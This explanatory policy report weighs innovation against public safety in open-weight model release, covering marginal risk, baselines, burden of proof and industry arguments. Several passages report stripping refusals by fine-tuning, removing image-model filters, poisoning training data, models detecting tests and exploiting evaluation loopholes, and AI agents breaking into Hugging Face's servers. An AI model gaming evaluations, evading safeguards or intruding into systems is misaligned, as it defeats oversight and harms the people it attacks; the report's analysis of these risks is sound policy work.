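# Innovation and public safety in open foundation model policy, and whether the two can be aligned

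## What open foundation models are, and what the claim says

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data that other people can adapt to many tasks, from writing software to summarising medical notes. Some developers keep their models on private servers and control access to them, as with the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Others, including Meta, the French company Mistral and several Chinese companies, release open foundation models, which anyone can download for free. Governments have argued over open models since at least October 2023, when the Biden administration ordered an assessment of their risks and benefits. Supporters expect them to spread innovation and access, and some also expect them to make AI safer. Critics object that nobody can take back a dangerous model once it is published. This report examines the claim that policy can serve both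 innovation and public safety without giving up much of either.

The developer of an open foundation model publishes its weights, a very large set of numbers. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* compares them to billions or trillions of dials, which an algorithm adjusts during training until the system can predict and generate humanlike text. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. The weights determine what a model does, so anyone with a copy effectively has the model. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific assessment written with guidance from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. Copying the weights takes only a download and some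 storage. Running the largest models costs more because they need clusters of specialised chips, but many people who could never train such a model can rent the machines to run one.

### Degrees of release

Bengio and colleagues distinguish seven options for developers, and the table adds what control the developer keeps under each. An API (application programming interface) lets one program send requests to another.

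| Release option | What outsiders can do | What control the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing | Complete |
| Hosted access | Use the model through a particular app or website | Can filter, log and block use, or withdraw the model |
| API access | Send requests from their own software | The same |
| API access with fine-tuning | Also train a version for their own needs | The same, and sets the terms of the training |
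| Open-weight | Download, run and change the model | Licence terms, which are hard to enforce |
| Weights, data and code, with restrictions on use | Also study how the developer trained the model | Licence terms, as above |
| Fully open source | All of this, for any purpose | Almost none |

In this debate, an "open" model usually means only one whose weights are widely available. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) uses this definition, whatever else the developer withholds, because the developer's control drops sharply once others can download the weights. Releasing the data and code as well changes what outsiders can learn about the model, but hardly changes what the developer can prevent. The 2023 US order used the same criterion.

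Open source is a stricter standard. Meta's Llama models come with restrictive licences and without their training code, so Bengio and colleagues do not class them as open source, though the press often does. The term also fits AI awkwardly, because programmers change ordinary software by editing its source code, and a model has no exact equivalent. Basdevant, François and colleagues (2024) ask in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* whether the training data or the weights should count as the equivalent, and leave the question open. The distinction matters most for claims about transparency, because researchers need the training data as well as the model to check whether the model amplifies biases in that data.

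### Five properties, each with two edges

Kapoor and colleagues list five properties that set open-weight models apart: broader access, greater customisability, the ability to run locally, no way to recall the model, and no way for the developer to monitor its use. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) still builds on this list, two and a half years and several generations of models later.

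Access is broad because developers can hardly limit it. Meta intended its first LLaMA model, released in 2023, for approved researchers, but copies soon circulated more widely. A university laboratory and a fraud ring can download the same file, although some legitimate users and some criminals lack the skill or hardware to use it.

Customisation mostly means fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model to change its behaviour or skills. It takes far less computing power than the original training. Developers use it to adapt models to minority languages, legal drafting or clinical notes. Fine-tuning on different examples can also train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Some developers of closed models sell fine-tuning too and can run into the same problem, but they decide which methods to allow and can stop a customer from using the service.

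Distillation is a related technique that trains one model on the outputs of another. It requires only the model's answers, so a competitor can attempt it on a closed model through ordinary paid access. Keeping weights secret therefore does not fully prevent others from copying a model's abilities.

A hospital or bank can also run an open-weight model on its own machines, without sending confidential records to anyone. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds the case of a search and rescue drone, for which a delay of even a few tens of milliseconds in reaching a distant data centre may be too long. But the developer of an open-weight model does not, by default, see how people use it, while the developer of a closed model can notice a customer who keeps asking how to break into power stations and close the account. Many users of open-weight models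 do rent them from a hosting company, which knows what it is hosting and could do some monitoring.

Critics of open models most often point out that a released model cannot be recalled. If someone discovers a dangerous ability or a security flaw, the developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. Download sites such as Hugging Face can remove a model, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual misuse but a weak one against determined people. Permanence also benefits people who depend on a particular model. Closed developers regularly retire old models, and scientists can then no longer repeat experiments that depended on them. A company that has built a product on downloaded weights can keep using them even if the developer retires the model.

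A government therefore cannot keep the good properties and legislate away the bad ones, because they are the same properties. It can try to influence which abilities a model has when its weights are released, how hosts and users behave afterwards, and how well the rest of society can withstand misuse.

### Safeguards in the weights and safeguards around them

Safeguards are measures against misuse, and whether they remain in place after a model is published depends on where they are applied. Some are built into the weights. A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, or leave hazardous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. For example, Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot says it cut hacking data before publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3. Other safeguards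 are applied by whoever runs the model, including filters that check requests and answers, logs of use, and bans on particular customers.

Closed developers use safeguards both in the model's weights and around the model. With open weights, whoever runs the model decides whether to add the surrounding safeguards, and a criminal will not add them. Protection then depends on what is in the weights, where fine-tuning can undo a trained refusal. Leaving harmful material out of the training data should hold up better, since fine-tuning has less to bring back, though Bengio and colleagues warn that the model may also lose useful abilities.

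Basdevant and colleagues also conclude that safety is better treated as an attribute of a whole system than of a model. A model lacks the context to judge many requests. For example, the text of a convincing fake email from a bank is the same whether a security trainer or a thief wants it. This is a fair point, but it is awkward for supporters of openness, because a hostile user can leave out the parts of the system that do have context.

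### What the aims mean

"Innovation" covers new products and services that people build on a model, and also research, including AI safety research that needs direct access to weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats these as separate benefits and adds two more, outside oversight of AI developers and wider sharing of AI's benefits and of power over it. More openness does not guarantee more innovation in every respect. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, points out that free models may take revenue from the companies that pay for expensive research. Kapoor and colleagues note that open developers generally lack the records of user conversations that closed developers learn from.

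"Inclusion" refers to who can take part. Communities that cannot afford to train a model, or whose language no large company has supported, can adapt an existing open one. Adapting it also gives them some say over what the model will and will not do, which the developer alone decides under closed release.

"Public safety" means protection from serious harms, which vary widely. Fraud and fake intimate images already have many victims. An AI-assisted biological attack could kill a great many people, but concern about it rests more on tests and argument than on past attacks. A policy that works well against fraud may do nothing to prevent a biological attack.

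The "public interest" is wider than safety. CSET names five priorities people bring to the debate: research and innovation, national security and international competition, oversight, safety and security, and a balanced distribution of power in the industry. A rule that left advanced AI to three or four companies might reduce misuse and still be against the public interest if those companies then raised prices or captured their regulators. Two people who both put safety first can still disagree about open models, because one expects more people to find flaws and the other expects more people to exploit them.

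Whether innovation and safety can be "aligned" is a question about the aims of policy. AI researchers also use the word to describe a model that behaves as its developers intend, which is a separate problem.

### Three positions

The weak claim is that some available set of policies can deliver most of the innovation from open models with acceptable public safety. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) defends a version of this claim. It proposes releasing models in tiers that depend on "concrete, testable safety criteria" and withholding any model that nobody can release safely. Defenders of the weak claim tend to favour targeted interventions (rules aimed at a specified risk, capability or actor) over restrictions on open models as a class.

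The strong claim is that openness itself makes AI safer, so promoting it serves both innovation and public safety. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter that Meta, Microsoft, Mozilla and others also signed, comes close to this when it says openness may be "one of the most important paths to AI safety and security".

The view opposed to both is that each gain in openness reduces safety. Few people hold it about every model. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation that CSET quotes, argued that openness had been good for most software, but that for some highly capable future models the risks might be extreme enough to outweigh the benefits. Amodei (2026) is chief executive of Anthropic, a closed developer with a commercial stake in the answer. In *Our position on open-weights models*, he calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities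 a public good and denies that his company ever sought a ban. On this milder view, openness reduces safety only once models reach some level of capability, and the disagreement is about where that level lies.

On the strong claim, safety increases as models become more open, while on the trade-off view it decreases. The weak claim is compatible with either, since it requires only that models can be open enough and safe enough at the same time. Someone can accept that every release reduces safety slightly and still hold the weak claim. Much of the public debate conflates the strong and weak claims. Evidence that open models have caused some harm counts against the strong claim but may not count against the weak one.

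The weak claim is also the hardest to test, because "most", "acceptable" and "available" all need to be defined. It would gain support if developers kept publishing capable models under some set of rules, people kept building on them, and neither tests nor incident records showed serious added harm. It would fail, at least for the model concerned, if an ability proved both widely useful and gravely dangerous, the model's safeguards were easy to remove, and no outside defence, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, was ready in time. A policy that works only if every government adopts it is not "available" while some refuse.

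Examples of outsiders finding flaws are not enough to establish the strong claim, because somebody must also repair each flaw and people with old copies must install the repair. Convincing evidence would be a comparison of similar open and closed models in which the open ones became safer faster and defenders gained more than attackers. Evidence that attackers chose open models because nobody was monitoring their use would count against the claim.

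The trade-off view depends on uplift, meaning how much a model improves a person's success at a task compared with the tools they would otherwise use. If people using an open model with its safeguards removed do better at a dangerous task than people using closed models and a search engine, then releasing the model adds danger, which researchers call marginal risk. If they do no better, release adds almost no risk for that task. A few years without a catastrophe are only weak evidence that the risk of one is low, since they are likely whether the yearly chance is one in a thousand or one in fifty.

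In December 2026 the strongest public models are closed, and the best open-weight ones are mostly Chinese and some months behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a general index on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on 3 December. The best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot had put on Hugging Face a month earlier (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). A closed model had reached its score 93 days before. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. This capability lag varies by field. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) puts the leading open-weight model in cybersecurity, from the Chinese company Z.ai, further back than Kimi is on the general index. Chinese companies have their own reasons to publish weights. US export controls limit their supply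 of advanced chips, and open weights let other firms run their models for customers they could not serve themselves. A US law on releases would bind Amazon, but it could not stop Moonshot from publishing in China.

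## Marginal risk and the standard of evidence for restricting a release

Most of the harms people fear from open models were possible before those models existed. Fraudsters already wrote convincing emails, and much of what a language model can explain about dangerous viruses is also on the internet. A government deciding whether to restrict a release therefore needs to estimate the release's marginal risk, which is the danger it adds to what was already there. The government also needs to decide how good that estimate must be before it acts.

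### Six steps, applied to one misuse

Kapoor and colleagues adapted threat modeling from computer security into a six-step procedure for estimating the marginal risk of one misuse at a time. One of their two worked examples is digitally altering pictures to show real people in sexual situations without their consent.

The analyst first specifies the threat by stating what the misuse is, who would commit it, how, and with what resources. "Cyber risk" is too broad, because a lone hacker and a state agency work in different ways. For altered intimate images, the perpetrators are typically individuals, or groups on platforms such as Reddit and Telegram, who target public figures and people they know.

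The existing risk and the existing defences come next, both assessed without open foundation models. People had long used Photoshop to make such pictures, and by 2020 a Telegram bot running on older AI techniques had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. The software ran on ordinary computers, so defenders could do little to stop people making the images and concentrated on limiting their distribution. Social media platforms can remove them, and a nonprofit called Stop NCII coordinates removal of known images across platforms.

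The fourth step is to look for evidence that open models add to the existing risk, and in this case they did. Users can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and once somebody shares the tuned version, people without any expertise can use it far more easily than Photoshop. Closed developers can block such requests, but users of open models can easily get around the filters. Several incidents had already harmed real people. Kapoor and colleagues add that anyone comparing an open release with a closed one should check how well the closed developer's safeguards work, since people get around those too.

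The fifth step is to ask how hard it would be to defend against the added risk, including with defences that don't exist yet. Many image models run on a phone or a laptop, so nobody can now stop them from spreading. It is still feasible to act against sites that distribute versions tuned for this purpose, and against the images themselves. New laws may help less than their sponsors hope, because people often share the images through anonymous or encrypted channels.

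Finally, the analyst states the assumptions and uncertainties. Safer future models would not solve this problem, because people would keep misusing the old ones, and strict moderation on large platforms could push the abuse onto smaller platforms. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models posed considerable marginal risk here and that good defences would be hard to find.

For their other worked example, the automated search for security flaws in software, Kapoor and colleagues instead estimated that the marginal risk was low. They knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded in using open models for this, and attackers already had free tools. Defenders could use the same models and had better access to the systems they were protecting. The estimate depended on an explicit assumption that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. Stating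 the assumption shows analysts what to recheck, and it needs rechecking in 2026 because Bengio and colleagues report more evidence of criminals and state-linked groups using AI in real attacks.

### What the published studies had shown by early 2024

Kapoor and colleagues then took one published study on each of seven misuses and checked each study against the six steps. The table gives their ratings on the fourth step (evidence of added risk) and the main omissions they found.

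| Misuse | Evidence of added risk from open models | What the study left out |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised scam emails | None | Whether the emails get past the protections in email services and operating systems |
| Malware | None | Who the attackers are, and how open models compare with closed ones or the internet |
| Disinformation | None, though it showed that text becomes cheaper to produce | Whether the text persuades anyone, and what it costs to spread |
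| Biological attack | None | What is already online, and controls on raw materials and DNA synthesisers |
| Voice-cloning fraud | Partial | Much direct comparison with closed models |
| Altered intimate images | Partial | Comparison with Photoshop and closed models, and existing defences |
| Child sexual abuse images | Full | Nothing significant |

Only the last study, by Thiel and colleagues (2023), completed all six steps. It did so while the harm was still small, with less than 1% of the abuse material on the forums it examined being photorealistic and computer-generated. Thiel and colleagues traced most of that share to Stable Diffusion, an open image model, and described how users had disabled its watermarks. They also explained who would be burdened, including moderators, who must distinguish real children from increasingly lifelike fakes, and police, who face a surge of such images.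 A complete case for marginal risk can therefore be made before the damage is widespread.

It is easy to read too much into the other six results. Kapoor and colleagues chose one study per misuse rather than reviewing everything published, and some of those studies were not designed to compare open models with anything. They say that a gap does not make a study wrong. Missing evidence of added risk also does not show that the added risk is low. Kapoor's co-authors included staff of Meta, GitHub and Hugging Face, which have an interest in open release, but most of the team worked at universities and non-profit organisations, and they published the reasons for every rating.

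Two studies from early 2024 provided some direct evidence that the risk for biological attacks was low, finding that language models did not significantly improve access to the necessary information compared with the internet. Those findings apply to the models of the time, and by 2025 several companies were adding safeguards because their tests could no longer rule out meaningful help to novices. The term "marginal risk" has spread faster than the practice of measuring it. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published in November 2026, most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools and closed models.

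### How small additions build up

Assessing each release separately can miss the combined effect of several releases. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up to a substantial rise in total risk, even if each looks acceptable.

Small marginal risks can compound over successive releases. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that a certain serious harm has a 1% chance of happening each year, and that ten models are released in turn, each raising that chance by a tenth of its current level. The first release raises it to 1.1%, the second to 1.21% and the tenth to about 2.6% (1% × 1.1¹⁰). No single release adds more than a quarter of a percentage point to the annual risk. But the chance of the harm happening at least once in a decade rises from slightly less than 10% at the original annual risk to 23% at the final one.

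A limit on how much each release may raise the risk would not limit the total increase. If a regulator forbids any release that raises the risk by more than 10%, a developer whose model would raise it by 21% can still release it by publishing an intermediate model first. Each release then raises the risk by 10%, because 1.1 × 1.1 is 1.21. *Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this objection and adds that the effect grows with the number of developers. If ten companies each raise the risk by 1% in a month, the total rises by about 10%.

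Whether risk builds up this way depends on how much the models' capabilities overlap. A commenter on the post replied that once one developer's system is enough to cause a disaster, further systems add much less. The same often holds for misuse, since a criminal with one capable model gains little from a second that is equally good. In the example, ten equally capable models might leave the risk near 1.1%, and the climb to 2.6% is plausible only if each model can do something harmful that the last could not. The overlap is rarely complete, since models with different strengths can be more useful together than separately. Better defences could also lower the total risk between releases. Someone has to track the total to know which of these is happening.

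### Compared with what?

Tracking the total increase in risk requires a baseline, and *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes the two main choices. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI, for example one with only the technology of 2023, while a post-AI baseline includes the riskiest models already available. In the example, the tenth release adds 0.24 percentage points compared with the ninth, and brings the total increase over the world before any of the releases to 1.6 points. A regulator can use the smaller figure to judge what stopping this release would achieve, and the larger one to judge whether the overall risk is still tolerable.

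*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the increase in risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. Quantifying a pre-AI baseline is possible but laborious. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates one from historical frequencies, incident reports and case studies, with experts reviewing each scenario. That should work better for fraud, which has millions of past cases, than for biological attacks, which have few.

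Developers have not settled on whether to measure marginal risk against a fixed baseline or a moving one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google and Meta, sees drawbacks to both. A fixed baseline could hold back a careful developer while others proceed with weaker safeguards, and a moving one can lead to what the Forum calls "risk creep". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that total risk could rise undetected if baselines are inconsistent and keep shifting. For open-weight models, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects any policy that judges each release by comparison with the previous one, calling it a "slippery slope".

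Still, there is a good argument for the moving baseline. Anyone can already download the best Chinese open-weight models. If the US government barred Amazon from publishing a weaker model, it would deprive Amazon's users of the benefits and do little to hinder criminals. When models already published make the total risk too high, a government can't lower it by blocking another of the same kind. It has to spend on defences and restrict only models that would add new risks.

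The marginal risk argument is more troubling when developers apply it to their own models. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred in some way to risk relative to competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. As of October 2025, OpenAI's framework allowed it to reduce safeguards if a rival released an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI would have to confirm the facts rigorously, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind's framework also permits the company to cite marginal risk relative to competitors when it justifies a deployment, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Under clauses like these, one poorly protected open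 release could lead developers to loosen safeguards on closed models too.

Williams and colleagues doubt that the total risk would stay the same in such a case. It would only if criminals knew about the rival's model, could switch to it easily and gained nothing from using both. Someone without the skill or hardware to run an open model can find it hard to switch from a closed one.

Meta's framework treated a model as critically risky only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". If two developers published equally dangerous models in the same week, each could truthfully say that the catastrophe would have been possible without its model. Williams and colleagues compare this to the case of a worker who develops cancer after working at five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough. Each mine's operator can claim that its negligence made no difference,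 but some courts still hold all the operators liable.

### When a release cannot be undone

Errors in these estimates do more harm when a release can't be reversed. Suppose that in the earlier example the public would accept a risk of up to 1.5% a year, and the fifth release raises the risk to 1.6%. If the models are closed and somebody notices, the developer can withdraw the fifth or put stronger filters around it. If they are open, stopping the sixth leaves the risk at 1.6%, and regulators using a post-AI baseline will treat that level as normal when they judge the next model.

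The risk from a published model can also grow after the assessment, as people fine-tune it and connect it to new tools. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model from January 2025, whose improved reasoning made misuse more practical wherever people could still bypass its refusals with prompts. The framework recommends a new assessment after certain changes, but with open weights, that assessment can only prompt better defences.

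Some delay is reasonable because a developer can publish a withheld model later but cannot take back a published one. However, delay also means lost research and products. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure does not count these losses or weigh the benefits of a release against its risks.

### Who has to prove what

Kapoor and colleagues put the burden of proof mainly on those who want restrictions. They advise governments to fund independent research first, and to consider further intervention once the uncertainty about a misuse has narrowed and the marginal risk proves significant. Rules that burden open developers heavily should, in their view, need "sufficient justification". They reason that a law holding developers responsible for how others use a model is difficult for a closed developer to comply with and may be impossible for an open one, who cannot see or stop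 that use. If the feared harm turns out to be small, such a law would have ended open releases with little benefit to safety.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to neglect some risks systematically. Evidence accumulates fastest for harms that are frequent and visible, so rare or new ones never meet the standard in time. They point out that the tobacco industry around 1965 and the fossil fuel industry around 1985 used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They think regulation should first aim to find out what the risks are. They list 15 measures for doing so and argue that Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the US could all do more.

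Developers of open models do not normally see how people use them, so a lack of recorded misuse is weaker evidence of safety for open models than for closed ones. A rule that required documented harm before restricting a release would therefore be most lenient toward the kind of release that is hardest to observe.

The evidence needed to justify restricting a release should depend on how much harm the release could cause. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that society loses 1 unit of value in research and products if a model is held back, and that holding it back would fully prevent the harm in question. If that harm amounts to 5 units, restriction is worthwhile only when the release adds more than a 20% chance of it. If the harm amounts to 1,000 units, any added chance above 0.1% is enough. Policymakers can therefore consistently demand solid proof before restricting a model over fraud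 and accept much weaker evidence when the risk is a pandemic.

This reasoning also has the well-known weakness that anyone can justify any restriction by imagining a large enough disaster. The probability assigned to the disaster needs a basis, such as a specified attacker, a test or a comparable past event. The six steps help establish that basis, even for people who would set a lower standard of evidence than Kapoor and colleagues do.

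### The California report

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most advanced models, and asked three academics to lead a study of what the state should do instead. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) takes no position on any particular law. It recommends that policymakers centre their calculations on marginal risk, measured against earlier technologies such as search engines. This pre-AI baseline avoids the problem of each new model becoming the standard for the next.

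Bommasani and colleagues argue that governments should consider evidence beyond observed harm. They note that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive damage. Medicine can insist on randomised trials because its science is mature. Since the science of testing AI is not yet mature, Bommasani and colleagues would also accept simulations, deliberate attempts to make models misbehave, and comparisons with past cases.

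Bommasani and colleagues' past cases include two that Casper and colleagues also use, tobacco and energy. Studies in the 1950s linked smoking to lung cancer, but US cigarette packets carried no mandatory warning until 1966. By then, companies whose own research confirmed the danger had spent years encouraging doubt. In energy, a 1968 report commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and melting ice caps. ExxonMobil's researchers later predicted warming with 63–83% accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections speculative. Bommasani and colleagues stress that they are not accusing AI companies of the same motives. They conclude from these cases that outsiders need access to what companies know about their products, and a way to verify it.

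These cases support the argument less firmly than they seem to, because they all involve warnings that we now know were right. A fairer sample would include warnings that were followed by little harm. Kapoor and colleagues describe one from AI. In 2019 OpenAI feared that its language model GPT-2 would produce disinformation on a large scale, so it released four versions of increasing size between February and November. It found no evidence of misuse in that time. People who want to wait for evidence can cite GPT-2 as a false alarm, while those who favour caution can answer that the nine-month delay did little harm and produced useful information. By contrast, when Stable Diffusion's developer released the model's weights with filters in 2022, users quickly removed the filters, and pornographic images of real people soon spread.

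The comparison with tobacco is also imperfect for open models. A cigarette company could keep its laboratory results secret for decades, whereas anyone can test a downloaded model and publish what they find. But most outsiders can do this only after the release, when the developer can no longer withdraw the model. The developer can also keep its pre-release test results and details of the training data private unless a law requires it to share them.

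The two camps disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. Rishi Bommasani, joint first author of the 2024 framework and a lead writer of the California report, also co-wrote *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which argues that when experts disagree, governments should speed up the production of evidence. Casper and colleagues want something close to this. Bommasani, Kapoor and Casper all helped write the *International AI Safety Report*, which describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may entrench ineffective rules and waiting may leave society exposed. Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* says that governments can also help scientists reach a consensus, including on what they do not yet know.

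Both camps favour disclosure of safety tests, access for independent evaluators, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harmful incidents. These measures can be adopted without first proving that open models are dangerous. But they cost money, and a small laboratory that publishes its weights for free may struggle to meet requirements that Google could easily meet. The California report itself warns against burdens that favour established companies.

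The remaining dispute is over what to do with a model that looks dangerous while the evidence is still coming in. More research will not settle this, because someone must also decide how much risk is acceptable, and developers have mostly avoided doing so in public. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored every company it reviewed below 25% on defining risk tolerance in terms that outsiders could verify.

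The tests are also becoming less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss a dangerous ability before release. An open developer has to base the whole decision on results available before release, and therefore needs better tests or a wider margin for error than a closed developer.

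## Arguments that openness serves both aims, and arguments that it does not

Where measurements are missing, people argue from who stands to benefit from a release. The main arguments appeared together in late July 2026, after Moonshot introduced Kimi K3 and reports spread that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, a coalition that Fortune (2026) described as led by Nvidia and Microsoft published the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. It had 235 signatories by 2 August (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*) and later about 270. They include the chip makers Nvidia, AMD and Intel, the cloud companies Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and the model developers Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, which signed late. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Amodei, replied on 27 July.

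### More defenders and more attackers

The signatories of NVIDIA's letter argue that closed models are not safe by default, because intruders can breach them, customers can misuse them, and they can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. They add that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. Open weights give such models to many more teams, who can also examine them and develop safeguards. The signatories conclude that openness may be one of the main routes to safety, but grant that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace.

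An incident that month supports the point about access. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that AI agents broke into the company's servers. Staff first tried to analyse the traces with hosted models, which refused because the requests contained real attack commands. They then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own machines, which also kept the attackers' data from leaving the company. According to Stout's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), the intruder was a set of closed models that OpenAI was testing. Still, a closed developer could have met the same need by giving vetted incident responders a version of its model with fewer refusals.

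Amodei doubts that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thinks the opposite is at least as likely. He worries most about biology, where a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while producing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. A milder version of this worry applies to computer security, where an attacker needs only one of the many ways in that a defender has to guard. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* cites early polling of experts who expected the balance to favour attackers, at least in the short term.

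A release makes the public safer if the defenders who gain access to the model prevent more harm than the attackers who gain access cause. As with marginal risk, this comparison includes only people who would not otherwise have had an equally good model.

In an example with invented numbers, ten criminal groups already have a model that can exploit a flaw in widely used software, and each causes $1 million of damage a month. Without an open release of the model, six months pass before someone finds the flaw and users install a patch, so the total damage is $60 million. A release gives the model to 20 more groups, but also to defenders who cut the delay to one month, so the total damage falls to $30 million. If users are slow to install the patch and the delay is three months, the damage is $90 million. With a delay of two months, the damage is the same as without a release.

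For a pathogen, suppose, again with invented numbers, that two groups could make it without the release, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of carrying out an attack that kills a million people. The expected toll is 2,000 deaths a year. The release adds 20 such groups, which raises the expected toll to 22,000. If added defenders speed up vaccines enough to save a quarter of the victims, the expected toll is still 16,500. They would have to save 91% of the victims to bring it back to 2,000.

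The number of attackers that a release adds depends on how easily they could find a similar model elsewhere. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this mathematically. A state agency or a rich criminal group can steal weights, distil a hosted model or use a foreign release, while a small organisation defending itself often cannot. Commey assumes that each group finds substitutes at a constant rate, after an average of 1.05 years for sophisticated attackers and 1.43 years for defenders. On those assumptions, withholding a model would delay defenders more than sophisticated attackers. After one year, 50% of the defenders would still lack a substitute (e^−0.70), compared with 39% of the attackers (e^−0.95).

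Commey does not conclude that developers should publish. Amateur attackers have few other sources, so nearly all of them gain something new from a release, which nobody can reverse. Commey compares four policies: controlled access, early access for chosen defenders followed by public release, open weights with default safeguards, and open weights with hardly any safeguards. Each policy comes out best for some combination of inputs, and how often it does depends strongly on the input ranges Commey allows.

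*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), which models a developer's choice between releasing to everyone and releasing to defenders first, gives some support to early access for defenders. In its analysis, defenders benefit from being ahead of attackers, but giving both sides a better model at once leads to more attacks and leaves defenders no better off. This weakens the signatories' case, since they ask only that defenders have models comparable to the attackers'. However, a head start helps only if defenders install their protection in time. If installation takes six months on average and public release comes six months after early access, Commey's assumptions imply a 52% chance that a given defender finishes before the release and before attackers find a substitute.

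Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, regards the lag between closed and open models as a natural buffer. He argues in *Kimi K3* that it is safest for the best models to be available under control for several months before similar ones become open. The buffer helps only if defenders can use the closed models in the meantime. According to Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, US government directives had effectively barred defenders from using the best American models for cybersecurity when K3 appeared.

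### The comparison with open-source software

The signatories also appeal to the history of open-source software, which supports most of the internet and much of the US military's work. Publishing code lets more people find flaws for maintainers to repair, so transparency can be more secure than secrecy. The signatories expect the same of AI models.

In *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026), Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues dispute that the reasoning carries over, even to a model whose developer publishes everything. The table follows their comparison, except for the last row, which comes from Artzi's *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026).

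| Question | Open-source software | Model with open weights, data and training code |
|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders understand it by reading it? | Yes, programmers write code for people to read | Not from the weights, which have no clear link to behaviour |
| Can they check that the published materials produced it? | Yes, cheaply, by rebuilding the program | Rarely, since training is costly and gives different weights each time |
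| Can someone hide a malicious function? | With difficulty, if many people review the code | Yes, sometimes with a few poisoned documents among the training data |
| How do maintainers repair a flaw? | They edit the code | Quick fixes are unreliable, and retraining is expensive |
| Who pays? | Mostly volunteers, with their time | Someone who can buy chips and electricity |

Outsiders have even less to work with for most open-weight models, because the developers withhold the data and much of the code. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) compares the weights to a finished product without its blueprint. Attackers can also use the weights to design better attacks or remove the model's refusals. Zingg and colleagues therefore doubt that hardening an open model against attack improves security much.

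Scrutiny of open models still has value. A customer of a closed model cannot be sure that the company is running the model it advertises, or that it has not changed the model since last week. Zingg and colleagues describe methods for proving that a given training run produced a given model, which could change this, but so far the methods are practical only for small models. Researchers with an open model's weights can confirm that they all have the same file, examine the model's internal workings, and check the developer's claims against the model's behaviour. What they learn can improve later models, including closed ones, even if nobody can repair the copies already in circulation. The software comparison is therefore stronger evidence that openness helps people find flaws than that it gets them fixed.

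### Competition and concentrated power

The signatories expect open weights to create competition among model developers and among suppliers of chips, cloud services and applications. Competition lowers prices, and customers who can run a model themselves do not depend on a single supplier. The signatories also argue that openness improves safety, because a few closed models serving everyone would be single points of failure. Stout warns that banning open models would give a handful of US companies a legally protected market. Amodei agrees that open weights strengthen competition, at least for some uses.

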